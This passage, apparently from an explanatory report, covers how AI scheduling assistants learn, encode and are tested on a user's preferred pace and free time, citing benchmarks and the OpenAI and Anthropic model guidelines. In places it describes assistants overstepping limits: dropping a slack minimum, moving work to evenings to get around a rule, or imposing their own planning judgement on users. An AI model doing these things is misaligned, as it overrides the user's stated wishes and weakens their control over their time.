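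GPT-5 is well behind today's best models, which would probably make fewer mistakes. The test is also somewhat artificial. In one example, a doctoral student must choose between an equipment check from 14:32 to 14:40 and a reading group that starts at 14:38 and lasts over an hour. The correct answer is to accept the check and decline the reading group, but a real student would go to both and arrive at the reading group two minutes late.

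### How PEARL learns priorities

Li and colleagues' training method, PEARL, gives the model a memory called the Strategy Hub. The memory starts empty and holds up to ten short pieces of advice about the user, such as whose meetings come first. At each scheduling conflict, the model can read or rewrite this list before it decides.

PEARL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. At clash $t$ of $N$, the reward is

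$$\lambda_f r_{\text{format}} + \lambda_a r_{\text{decision}} + 0.5\,\frac{t}{N}\, r_{\text{ranking}} + 0.5\left(1-\frac{t}{N}\right) r_{\text{memory}}$$

The model earns the format reward for a usable answer, the decision reward for picking the right event, and the memory reward for using the Strategy Hub. The ranking reward gives partial credit. With five events, for example, ranking the right one second earns 0.75.

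The weights shift over each training run of 20 clashes because the model has little information about the user at the start. At the second clash, using the memory has a weight of 0.45 and ranking has a weight of 0.05. By the eighteenth, these weights have swapped. The training compares each attempt with others at the same point in the run, so the model isn't penalised for having less information early on.

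Li and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B, a small model. The table compares it with GPT-5 and with other versions of the same model, including one trained only to imitate correct answers.

| Model | Errors over the year | Mistakes in 104 decisions | Errors in last quarter compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 36 | 9% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 47 | 3% more |
| Qwen3-4B with the memory but no training | 41% | 43 | 5% fewer |
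| Qwen3-4B trained on correct answers | 27% | 28 | 33% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B with PEARL | 12% | 12 | 76% fewer |

The gain is large, and the third row suggests that it comes mainly from learning how to use the memory. But the same software generated the training and test calendars, so part of what PEARL learned may be how that software assigns priorities. Real users also rarely tell an assistant clearly whether each decision was right.

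The bigger problem for pace is that the agent has to accept exactly one event at every clash, so even an exhausted user gets another meeting. The agent can learn that a user prefers the equipment check to the reading group, but never that the user wants the hour empty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their calendars leave out fatigue, stress and not being in the mood for meetings. Adding "none of these" as an option, and sometimes making it the correct one, would let the same training method teach an agent when to leave time free.

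An assistant could use the Strategy Hub to find out what pace its user wants. Each strategy is a short piece of text, so the assistant could show the list to the user, who could delete "accepts late meetings" and add "keep Thursday evenings free".

### The pull of the earliest slot

An assistant that doesn't know which free time its user prefers still has to propose one. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, November 2026) examines how language models choose in this situation. It includes 72 calendar problems, each with two to six valid meeting times. Hou and Tang removed the instruction to find the earliest valid time.

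When the researchers asked the same question repeatedly, all six open-weight models favoured one answer much more often than chance. In five of them, the earliest feasible time predicted that answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, chose the earliest time less often than chance.

Shuffling the participants, busy periods and days in the problem didn't make any model's answers more varied. Telling a model to consider the possible times in a random order did add variety, but four of the six models then gave too many invalid answers. When extra facts ruled out the usual time, the models could often find other valid ones.

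Hou and Tang asked for one meeting at a time and didn't test commercial models, so any conclusion about how an assistant would fill a whole day is an inference. Suppose an assistant adds 45-minute tasks to the example day one by one, always in the earliest gap. The first four go at 9:00, 11:00, 12:30 and 13:15. The user has 150 minutes of slack, but 120 of them come after 15:00, and there is no break between the end of lunch and 15:00. This schedule would suit someone who likes to finish early, but someone who likes slow mornings would get the opposite of what they want, even though the day has plenty of slack.

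The effect could be worse over a week. If "earliest" also means today before tomorrow, the assistant puts each new task in the nearest gap, so the person's free time is always a few days away.

This habit could also mislead an assistant that learns from users' choices. If it proposes 9:00 first and the user takes the first acceptable time, as PTIME's users may have done, it could conclude that the user likes early starts. A simple fix is to have ordinary code list the valid times and show a varied few in random order. This avoids the invalid answers and makes the user's choice more informative.

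### Do agents ask about preferences?

An agent could avoid much of this guesswork by asking, but current agents seem to do so rarely. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about preferences that will matter only later. The researchers wrote 284 hidden rules for 20 invented users, including 40 rules about scheduling. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events. Each agent first helped the user with everyday tasks and could ask any question while doing so. It then had to act while the user was offline, in situations where the obvious action would break one of the user's rules.

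The eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted correctly in only 15% to 24% of these situations, but in 82% to 97% when the researchers told them the relevant rule. The first scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept only situations in which an agent that didn't know the rule would usually fail. Still, the gap shows that the models could follow the preferences and mainly lacked the information.

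Encouraging the models to ask questions made little difference. Six of the eight still asked at most about one relevant type of question every seven sessions. Requiring them to ask in every session didn't help much either, because they mostly asked about the wrong things. Among the seven models that complied, only 6% to 10% of questions matched a hidden rule. Each user had about 28 sessions and 14 rules, so a model asked roughly 28 questions to discover about two rules.

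Pace is an easier case because designers already know it will matter, so they can write a few good questions in advance instead of relying on the model to think of them. They should still keep the list short, as Wu and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for asking could become intrusive. The researchers also recommend letting users change and delete what an agent remembers.

An assistant should also learn how much a user wants it to do alone. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* distinguishes between preparing a task in the background, suggesting it and carrying it out. In its study of 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent once misjudged which of these a participant wanted, even though the work was correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the agent behaved well again. Someone may be happy for an assistant to move a work call but want to approve anything on a Saturday, so the assistant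 should ask about work calls and Saturdays separately.

### What to ask, and when to ask again

Five questions would cover most of what a scheduler needs to know about pace:

1. "Here are three versions of a normal workday, with 30, 90 and 150 minutes left open. Which would you like most often?"
2. "Do you prefer your free time in one block or spread out, and at what time of day?"
3. "Which hours should I leave alone even when they look empty?"
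4. "If a meeting is cancelled, should I leave the time free or suggest something?"
5. "When everything won't fit, should I drop a task, ask for more time or extend your day?"

Berry and colleagues note that asking about preferences can change or even create them, so the wording of the question matters. An assistant that offers only 15, 30 and 45 minutes of slack suggests that 90 is excessive. Showing the options in a random order and allowing "none of these" would help. The assistant should also show the tradeoff in each option, such as finishing five tasks instead of seven, since almost everyone would choose more free time if they gave up nothing for it.

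Someone who has never used a scheduler can only guess at some of these answers, so it makes sense to ask again after about two weeks, using real days from the calendar as examples. After that, asking every three months is probably enough, plus whenever the user changes jobs, has a child or starts repeatedly overriding the plan. *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, an early paper by Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, argued that an assistant has to adapt to its user's changing needs to stay useful. Each extra question interrupts the user, and none of these studies tested how often to ask, so the intervals are guesses.

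Between these check-ins, the assistant can use overrides to adjust small details, such as whether the free block starts at 15:00 or 16:00. If the overrides suggest a bigger change, such as much less free time, it should ask the user before making it. If the user ignores the question, it should keep following their last answer.

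## How can the trade-off be written down for an assistant to follow?

If the user in the example day asks for 90 minutes of slack, the assistant still needs to know what to do when keeping it means leaving a task undone. The user could set a penalty for missing slack, a minimum, or a minimum with exceptions. In each case, the 90 minutes is the slack on the calendar in the morning, and tasks that run over will use some of it.

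### A price on missing slack

Say each task earns 10 points, and a schedule loses $w$ points for every minute by which its slack falls short of 90. A schedule with $n$ tasks and $s$ minutes of slack then scores

$$10n - w\max(0,\ 90 - s)$$

Seven tasks leave 15 minutes of slack, which is 75 too few, so they score $70 - 75w$. Six tasks score $60 - 30w$. Five tasks leave more than 90 minutes, so they score 50 for any value of $w$.

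| Points lost per missing minute | Seven tasks | Six tasks | Five tasks | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62.5 | 57 | 50 | Seven |
| 0.25 | 51.25 | 52.5 | 50 | Six |
| 0.40 | 40 | 48 | 50 | Five |

The seventh task takes 45 minutes of slack that the user wanted, so it is worth adding only if $45w$ is less than 10, or $w$ is below 0.22. The sixth task also takes 45 minutes of slack, but 15 of those are beyond the 90 minutes the user wanted, so it is worth adding if $30w$ is less than 10, or $w$ is below 0.33. Six tasks are therefore best when $w$ is between 0.22 and 0.33, and five are best when $w$ is above 0.33.

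Hardly anyone knows their own $w$, but it is easier to answer "How much of your 90 minutes would you give up to finish one more task?" Someone who says 40 minutes has a $w$ of 10/40, or 0.25, and gets six tasks. An answer of 50 minutes leads to seven tasks and 25 minutes to five, so a rough guess can change the day a lot.

Squaring the shortfall makes the best number of tasks less sensitive to $v$. If the schedule loses $v(90-s)^2$ points instead, six tasks are best for any $v$ between about 0.002 and 0.011, a fivefold range. The schedule also loses the most points per minute for filling its last few open minutes, which fits Sharif and colleagues' finding that people with almost no free time tend to be worse off.

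Using a weight $w$ has other problems. The score resets every morning, so a user with a $w$ of 0.25 could end up 30 minutes short every day, or ten hours short over 20 working days, without the score reflecting the pattern. It also rewards splitting tasks. If "write the report" becomes three 15-minute tasks, it earns 30 points instead of 10, although the work is the same. The program should therefore give points to the original task, not its pieces.

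### A minimum amount of slack

The user could instead require at least 90 minutes of slack. That leaves 240 minutes for tasks, which is enough for five but not for a sixth, however valuable it is. The user has to set only one number and can quickly check whether the assistant has kept to it.

The drawback appears when a sixth task is urgent. If one of the other five can wait until tomorrow, the assistant can swap the two and keep the 90 minutes. If all five are also due today, the assistant has to refuse the sixth, even if it is a form that a child needs for school the next morning.

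Six separate quarter hours would meet a 90-minute minimum but aren't much use for a walk, so the user may also want to ask for at least one longer block. And on a day when meetings leave only 80 open minutes, no schedule can meet the minimum, even one with no tasks. The designers have to decide in advance what the assistant does then. It could plan no tasks and report the problem, but a badly designed assistant might drop the minimum because it can't be met and fill the rest of the day.

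### A minimum with exceptions

A third version keeps the 90 minutes but names the cases in which the assistant may use some of them. For example, a task that is due today and comes from a client or a child's school may reduce the slack to 60 minutes. The user also sets an allowance for the week. If $s_d$ is the slack on day $d$, an allowance of an hour means that

$$\sum_d \max(0,\ 90 - s_d) \le 60$$

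An urgent sixth task on Monday uses 30 minutes of the allowance, and another on Wednesday uses the rest. If a third arrives on Thursday, the assistant has to ask the user. It can never plan seven tasks in one day without asking, because that would use 75 minutes of the allowance.

This version is more work for the user, who has to think of the exceptions beforehand and will miss some. Exceptions for clients and schools, for example, don't cover a neighbour who is locked out. Other people can also learn which words trigger an exception, and a client who marks every request "due today" could use up the allowance by Tuesday.

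The scheduler could treat the allowance as time to use up. If it used the full hour every week, the average slack over five days would be 78 minutes, not 90. Requiring a named exception each time makes this less likely. If the allowance resets on Monday, the user could also have short days on Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, four working days in a row. Counting the allowance over any seven-day period prevents this.

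For most people, a required minimum of slack, with exceptions, is probably the best of the three. A penalty for missing slack works well for choosing between schedules that all meet the minimum, or for someone who doesn't mind a packed day if the work is valuable enough.

### Should the assistant act, ask or do nothing?

Some cases will fall outside whichever version the user picks. In a 1999 paper, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz described how software could choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it could open the calendar, offer to help or do nothing.

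The method multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the user wants some change to the afternoon. With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| What the assistant does | Value if the user wants the change | Value if not | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a private task without asking | 10 | −10 | 6 |
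| Declines a meeting without asking | 10 | −90 | −10 |
| Asks first | 7 | −3 | 5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should move a private task without asking, but it should ask before declining a colleague's meeting, even when it is just as sure of what the user wants. The user can move the task back in seconds. If the assistant declines the meeting, the colleague may give the hour to someone else or take offence, and accepting later doesn't fully repair that.

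More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the change, $b$ the benefit if they do, $h$ the harm if they don't, and $c$ the cost of a question. Acting is worth $pb - (1-p)h$ and asking is worth $pb - c$, if the user answers correctly. Acting is therefore better than asking when

$$(1-p)h < c$$

The user gets the benefit whether the assistant acts or asks first, so the assistant should act without asking only if the expected harm is smaller than the nuisance of a question. Here it should move a private task without asking if it is more than 70% sure, but decline a meeting only if it is more than 97% sure. Below 30%, it shouldn't even ask, because the question isn't worth the interruption.

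The high threshold is hard to use in practice. If an assistant is "97% sure" but right only 85% of the time, declining has an expected value of $8.5 - 13.5 = -5$. Calendars and past choices are biased evidence of what people want, so an assistant can rarely tell whether its chance of being right is 85% or 97%. A simple rule to always ask before declining a meeting seems safer than the calculation.

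Doing nothing can also cause problems. If a meeting starts in ten minutes and the user is asleep, a colleague will be left waiting. The user can settle such cases in advance, for example by letting the assistant send a short apology.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

Asking for approval helps only if people read what they approve. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. The six simulated everyday tasks included setting alarms, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and some neither.

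Three of the tasks came with flawed plans. Between 79% and 97% of people who couldn't edit those plans still trusted them, depending on the task and on whether they could correct the actions. Being able to edit didn't make people clearly better at telling good plans from bad ones. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing the plan did repair one serious mistake. The plan for a task with two currency transactions put both into a single step, and the agent carried out only one. Of the people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got the right result, and nobody got it without editing.

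However, editing made the good plans worse. In the alarm task, the agent had to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday, then cancel Thursday's and change it to 8:00 in the evening. The original plan was correct, but only 75% to 82% of people ended up with the right alarms with editing, compared with 89% to 95% without it. Some participants may have tried to fix what looked like a mistake in the request, since few people want an evening alarm instead of a morning one.

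Correcting individual actions was more useful in the trip-planning task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate there was 3% to 6% when people couldn't step in and 22% to 23% when they could. But across all six tasks, the success rate was 56% for people allowed every kind of involvement and 54% for people allowed none. Being involved also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

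These results come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and today's agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. That doesn't necessarily make checking easier, because people may look less carefully at plans that are usually right. The participants were also working on someone else's errands in an unfamiliar format. People probably know their own schedules better, and an edit that an outsider thinks makes the plan worse may be what they want.

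Asking before declining a meeting is worth less if the user approves requests carelessly. Suppose they would approve half of the declines they don't want without reading them. If there is an 80% chance that the user wants the decline, asking is worth $8 - 9 - 3 = -4$, so the assistant would do better to leave the meeting alone. Frequent prompts also tend to lose their effect, so it makes sense to save questions for changes that are hard to undo.

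He et al. suggest that an agent could simulate the whole task so people can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. For a schedule, the assistant could show the finished day and the message it would send to a colleague. A user is less likely to approve "Decline Priya's 15:00 budget meeting, which she has already moved twice for you?" by accident than "Apply 4 changes?"

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

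A user's instructions add to the rules that AI companies have written for their own models. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Both documents are general, but they affect how an assistant handles a request about pace.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

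The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which predates the rewrite, has detailed rules about agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates between that version and the rewrite, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to those rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the rewritten Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. So the October 2025 rules are probably still a fair guide, although OpenAI changed some defaults in the rewrite.

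The two companies largely agree on autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Under either document, a user who asks for seven tasks should normally get seven. OpenAI's value of human agency also includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant could do this by mentioning that seven tasks leave only 15 minutes free.

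Both companies also want their models to consider a person's longer-term wellbeing. In the earlier Spec, OpenAI (2025) said the assistant may politely push back when a request seems to be against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic's wording comes closer than OpenAI's to describing a reflective preference. An assistant following either document could question a month of full days but shouldn't secretly plan lighter ones.

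OpenAI sets especially specific limits on delegated action. Its release notes compare an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The 2025 Spec says the agent must keep to that scope even when going beyond it seems better for the user. In the Spec's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer, and the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the peer on its own. By the same logic, if a user complains about a packed Thursday, the assistant may offer to decline a meeting but may not write to the organiser until the user agrees.

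Under the 2025 Spec, assistants should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. For an unwanted meeting, the assistant might similarly draft a reply without sending it, or propose another time. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats the moment before a potentially destructive action as a particularly good time for an agent to pause for confirmation.

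In another example from the 2025 Spec, a user wants the assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, the hotel area and a total budget of $4,000. An assistant could confirm limits on the user's time in the same way, for example by saying, "I'll add no more than five tasks a day and leave your evenings alone." The Spec mentions time spent as a side effect that the user and the assistant may need to agree on. But its sample record of an agreed scope has a field for maximum cost and none for a daily limit on activity, which would have to go in the free text.

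These documents describe how the companies hope their models will behave. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI said in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz criticises many examples in the new Spec for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. So a user who cares about a 90-minute minimum is better off if ordinary code also checks it.

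### When the employer supplies the assistant

An employer that provides an assistant may want more scheduled in an employee's day than the employee does. Under the 2025 Spec, an instruction from a developer, the customer who builds a product on OpenAI's model, outranks one from a user. An employer that builds its own scheduling assistant would be the developer, so its instruction to accept every client meeting between 9:00 and 17:00 would override an employee's request to keep 15:00 free.

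OpenAI justified giving developers so much freedom partly by arguing that products with overly restrictive rules would do worse in an open market. That argument works for a consumer app but is much weaker at work, where employees usually can't switch assistants without changing jobs. OpenAI also promised users of its own consumer products that they could see the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encouraged organisations to offer the same openness but didn't require it, so an employee might never learn why the assistant keeps filling their free hour.

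Anthropic also ranks its own guidance above that of "operators", the businesses that build on Claude, and generally ranks operators above users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. People could disagree about whether a steady loss of breaks works against those interests.

The employer can sensibly decide what has priority during paid hours, and the employee can decide everything else, but this division can still go wrong. Suppose the employer requires six tasks and the employee requires 90 minutes of slack. Together they need 360 minutes, and the example day has only 330. If the scheduler treats both demands as fixed and working hours as flexible, it will end the day at 17:30. Both demands would appear to be met, but the employee would have lost half an hour of their evening to get the slack.

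When two rules conflict, the assistant should tell the employee and let them take it up with their manager. It should also say when a company rule prevents it from doing something. Labour law may entitle workers to breaks, and employers should build these in as hard constraints that no setting can remove.

### When a family shares one

In a family, nobody is clearly in charge of everyone's time. Under the 2025 Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level, so if two parents share an account, the more recent instruction would apply. One parent could ask on Sunday to keep Thursday evening free, and the other could fill it on Monday without knowing about the request.

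Adding up everyone's points doesn't solve this either. Suppose both parents are already short of slack, and one loses 0.2 points per missing minute while the other loses 0.4. A 45-minute errand lowers the total by 9 points if the first parent does it and by 18 if the second does. The program would give every errand to the first parent, who minds less, until that parent had no open time left. Both parents would learn to exaggerate how much they mind.

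A fairer rule gives each adult their own minimum, which only that adult can lower. The assistant could put an event on the shared calendar when one parent asks, but it would need the other parent's consent before assigning them the driving. When an errand would take both parents below their minimums, the assistant should show them the problem and let them sort it out, perhaps by taking turns.

The trade-off is harder to write down for children because parents reasonably make many decisions for them. OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 encourage involving parents when there is a credible risk of harm, but wanting a free Saturday doesn't pose such a risk. Parents might decide on school and medical appointments and let the teenager set a minimum amount of free time for the rest of the week.

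The interests of other people in the user's meetings also count. Under the 2025 Spec, agents should minimise disruption to people who aren't users, so an assistant shouldn't move a colleague's meeting three times to protect one user's free hour. A user who has accepted a meeting usually owes the other attendees some notice before cancelling, and an assistant could refuse to cancel anything less than 24 hours ahead without explicit approval.

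### A sample instruction

The user in the example day could write something like this:

1. On workdays, leave at least 90 minutes open between 9:00 and 17:00, including one block of at least 30 minutes. Lunch doesn't count.
2. Don't suggest anything for this time unless I ask.
3. If a client or my child's school needs something the same day, move another task first. If nothing can move, you may reduce the open time to 60 minutes.
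4. Take no more than 60 minutes this way in any seven days. After that, ask me.
5. Don't make room by adding work before 9:00 or after 17:00, or by changing my alarm.
6. You may move my private tasks within working hours. Ask before you accept, decline or move anything that involves someone else, and show me the message first.
7. If I don't answer, leave the calendar as it is.
8. If you can't follow all of these, tell me which one is the problem and who set the rule that conflicts with it.
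9. Ask me in three months whether this still suits me, and keep following it until I reply.

The opening clause defines which hours count and excludes lunch so that a scheduler can't count those 30 minutes towards the 90. The block is only 30 minutes long so that the exception for urgent work remains possible, since a sixth task would leave gaps of 15, 15 and 30 minutes.

Telling the assistant not to suggest anything makes the time free slack. Without that instruction, the user could spend the hour turning down ideas even though the calendar shows it as empty.

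Only clients and the school can trigger the exception, so a message marked "urgent" isn't enough. The assistant first tries to move another task because that often solves the problem without touching the free time. The weekly limit keeps urgent days from becoming the normal pace, and it applies to any seven days in a row so that urgent days can't pile up at the end of one week and the start of the next.

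The ban on early and late work stops an assistant from keeping 90 minutes open during the day by moving a task to 19:00, which would otherwise be the easiest way around the minimum. The ban also protects the user's sleep.

The assistant can move private tasks without approval because the user can easily move them back. It needs approval for anything that involves another person, and showing the user the exact message it would send makes it harder to approve by habit. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant leaves the calendar alone, so silence never counts as consent, though the user may miss the chance to decline something in time.

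The clause about conflicts covers days with too many meetings and rules set by an employer. It also requires the assistant to identify who set the conflicting rule, because the user can change their own settings but has to talk to a manager about the company's rules.

The last clause matters because people's lives change. The 2025 Spec required that an agent's permission to act expire after a set time, which is a good rule for permissions. But a limit on how full the day may be should stay in force, since a user who forgets to renew it would otherwise go back to days with seven tasks and 15 minutes of slack.

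## How can one test whether an assistant respects a person's pace?

Someone who gives an assistant the sample instruction can count the open minutes after a week. A company or researcher has the harder job of finding out whether the assistant adjusts to thousands of people who want different things, and whether those people are better off for it. Most published scheduling tests measure something simpler, such as whether a plan breaks any rules.

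### What scheduling tests score

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 3,600 planning problems of three kinds: finding a time for a meeting, visiting friends around a city, and touring Europe by direct flights. The prompt supplied all the facts, such as travel times. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a single reference plan exactly.

In one calendar problem, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on a Monday. If meetings start on the hour or half hour, both are free at 9:30, 11:00, 11:30, 16:00 and 16:30. The prompt asks for the earliest time, so only 9:30 is correct. But that slot fills the one gap in Melissa's early morning, leaving her in meetings from 9:00 to 11:00. At 11:30 she would have half an hour free on either side, but Gerald would go straight into a two-hour block. The better time depends on the two people, which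 an exact-match score can't reflect.

In the problems about friends, the goal is to meet as many of them as possible. Like a count of finished tasks, this goal gives a model no credit for leaving someone out to make the afternoon more relaxed.

In 2024, no model solved half the problems of any kind. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for newer models on 50 problems of each kind.

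| Problem | Best score in 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 48.9% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Meeting friends | 47.0% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Trips | 34.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues consider the test saturated, meaning strong models have little room left to improve. They had a language model judge whether each plan matched the reference, so the old and new scores aren't strictly comparable.

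The scoring may explain GPT-5.4's strange result on trips. In one sample problem, the stays add up to 16 days but the trip lasts 14, which works only if each flight day counts for both cities. When Hou and Tang adapted these problems, none of their models produced a valid itinerary until the prompt explained the scorer's rules.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses much harder problems. Its 1,132 cases come from factory scheduling, project planning, nurse rosters and university timetables. Sharma and Sharma put these into ordinary language, and each model had to write a complete schedule without a solver. A program then checked each schedule against every hard rule and compared the valid ones with the best known solution.

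GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule 55.9% of the time, and the average for the 13 models was 15.2%. On a matched set of 470 problems, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 84.0% with plain wording to 61.5% when the researchers changed the setting, the phrasing and the order of the rules. With plain wording, its typical valid schedule was 4.3% worse than the best known, but a few were so bad that they raised the average to 747% worse.

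In 962 of these problems, the goal is to finish everything as early as possible. The nurse rosters and timetables have penalties for breaking softer rules, so they come closer to representing a person's preferences. But someone has to write the penalties before a program can apply them.

Neither test would detect a day that is too full for the user. In the example day, plans with seven, six, five or no tasks can all fit around the meetings and lunch and stay within working hours, so a check for broken rules would give them all full marks. Researchers could add the user's 90 minutes as another rule, but then the test would only show whether the model can follow a number that someone else has worked out.

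Newer tests cover other skills. *NL ⇒ Schedule* (Liao, Du and colleagues, 2026) evaluates schedules for several tasks at once. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies how assistants arrange meetings with each other without revealing too much about their users. CalConflictBench (Li and colleagues) tests which of several clashing events a model accepts.

### Do models leave decisions to the user?

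Tests of human agency come closer to measuring respect for a person's pace. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly by acting on the world around them. They tested 25 models on six behaviours, three of which matter for scheduling, using 500 invented messages for each behaviour. A second model scored each answer, starting at ten points and deducting some for every fault.

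| Behaviour | What the user writes | Average score | A scheduling equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | A request that lacks a crucial fact | 24% | "Plan my Thursday" |
| Avoids changing the user's values | A wish to put something odd, such as palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42% | Wanting a free hour more than a finished task |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | A request to make a major life decision | 39% | "Should I go part-time?" |

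Four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking questions, so the low average partly reflects older models. But those questions were about the current request, and Wu and colleagues found that agents are much worse at asking about preferences that will matter only later.

The row on values is the most relevant to pace, because an efficient assistant may treat a wish for empty time as a mistake to correct. Anthropic's models scored lowest on that row, at 25%, but highest on leaving important decisions to the user, at 60%. An overall agency score would not show that difference. Wanting a quiet afternoon is far more common than caring about palindromes, so models may respect that wish more often.

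Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. An assistant that asked a question before every change would score well on the first row but be exhausting to use. Each test is also a single message, so it can't show what happens after a week of small requests.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations and newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A language model played a user who kept pressing the assistant for up to six turns. One simulated user was deciding whether to move for a better job. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the options, but after the user demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." A tired user could press a scheduling assistant in the same way about working on Saturday.

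One part of the benchmark tests whether models impose their own judgement on a user's planning. The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 34.4% of conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in none of 420. Such a uniform failure may come from a badly written scoring rule, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say needs an audit before anyone blames the models.

Judging agency is difficult even for people. When Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score answers, the scorers' agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A test of pace can avoid much of this problem because ordinary code can count unscheduled minutes.

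### The same tasks at different paces

In a laboratory test, researchers could give a model the example day and ten 45-minute tasks, two of them due that day. The model would plan the day several times, with only the stated pace changing. The researchers would leave pace out of one prompt and request 60, 105 or 150 minutes of slack in the others. If tasks can't be split, those amounts leave room for exactly six, five and four tasks, so rounding can't explain a plan with the wrong amount of slack. The researchers could also request "a fairly light day" to see how the model interprets vague wording.

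Let $s_p$ be the average slack the model plans when the user asks for $p$ minutes. Its response to the stated pace is

$$R = \frac{s_{150} - s_{60}}{150 - 60}$$

A model that ignores the request has an $R$ of 0, and one that follows it fully has an $R$ of 1. If a model leaves 60 minutes for the first user and 105 for the second, $R$ is 45/90, or 0.5.

A model that always leaves 30 minutes too little would also have an $R$ of 1, so the testers should report the average miss in minutes too. They should also check that every plan includes both urgent tasks, because otherwise a model could do well by leaving out whatever is hardest to fit in.

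The prompt with no stated pace shows the model's default. If the plan leaves 60 minutes free, the model schedules people who state no pace as if they wanted six tasks. If the model replies with a question about how full the day should be, the testers can record the question, supply one of the paces and score the resulting plan.

Testers also need to know how much a plan changes for no good reason. Sharma and Sharma prepared three versions of 150 problems, with different random wording or order, and measured noise by the variation between versions. Changing only the order of the rules had an effect beyond that noise in five of the 13 models. Hou and Tang found that listing possible meeting times in a particular order also made models more likely to choose the first one that worked.

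Testers should shuffle the task list, reword each request and run every version perhaps 20 times. If rewording alone usually changes the slack in the schedule by 20 minutes, a 15-minute change after the user states a pace is very little evidence that the assistant is responding to it.

Total slack doesn't show whether the free time is useful. All three plans below contain five tasks and leave 105 minutes open.

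| Tasks start at | Longest open block | Open before noon |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00, 11:00, 12:30, 13:15, 15:00 | 75 minutes, from 15:45 | 30 minutes |
| 11:00, 12:30, 13:15, 15:00, 15:45 | 60 minutes, from 9:00 | 75 minutes |
| 9:00, 11:00, 12:30, 15:00, 16:15 | 45 minutes, from 13:15 | 30 minutes |

A user who likes slow mornings would prefer the second plan, and one who wants to stop early would prefer the first. Half the prompts could state such a preference. Testers could then check whether the model moves the free time without reducing it.

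### Does the pace survive a week of requests?

An assistant may plan a good Monday and still gradually fill the week. In a test for this, the user states a preferred pace once, and about 20 new requests then arrive over five simulated days. Most should be ordinary tasks that could wait. A few should be awkward, such as a cancelled meeting, a request from a colleague who calls everything urgent, and a school form that really is due the next morning.

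Suppose the user asked for 105 minutes a day and got 105, 105, 60, 60 and 15 over five days. The assistant kept 345 of the 525 minutes, or 66%. A program should then separate the minutes lost under an agreed exception from those the assistant took without permission. For example, an assistant that gave up 45 minutes for the school form should score higher than one that gave up the same time for a newsletter.

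The user should also change their preference during the test. *HorizonBench* (2026) criticises earlier memory tests for not distinguishing between a model that has failed to retain a preference and one that is still following an old one. A test can distinguish them if the default, the old preference and the new preference are all different numbers. Suppose the model leaves 60 minutes open each day by default, and the user asks on Monday for 105 minutes, then on Wednesday for 150 instead. If the model leaves 60 minutes open on Friday, it has probably failed to retain both requests. If it leaves 105, it is probably still following Monday's.

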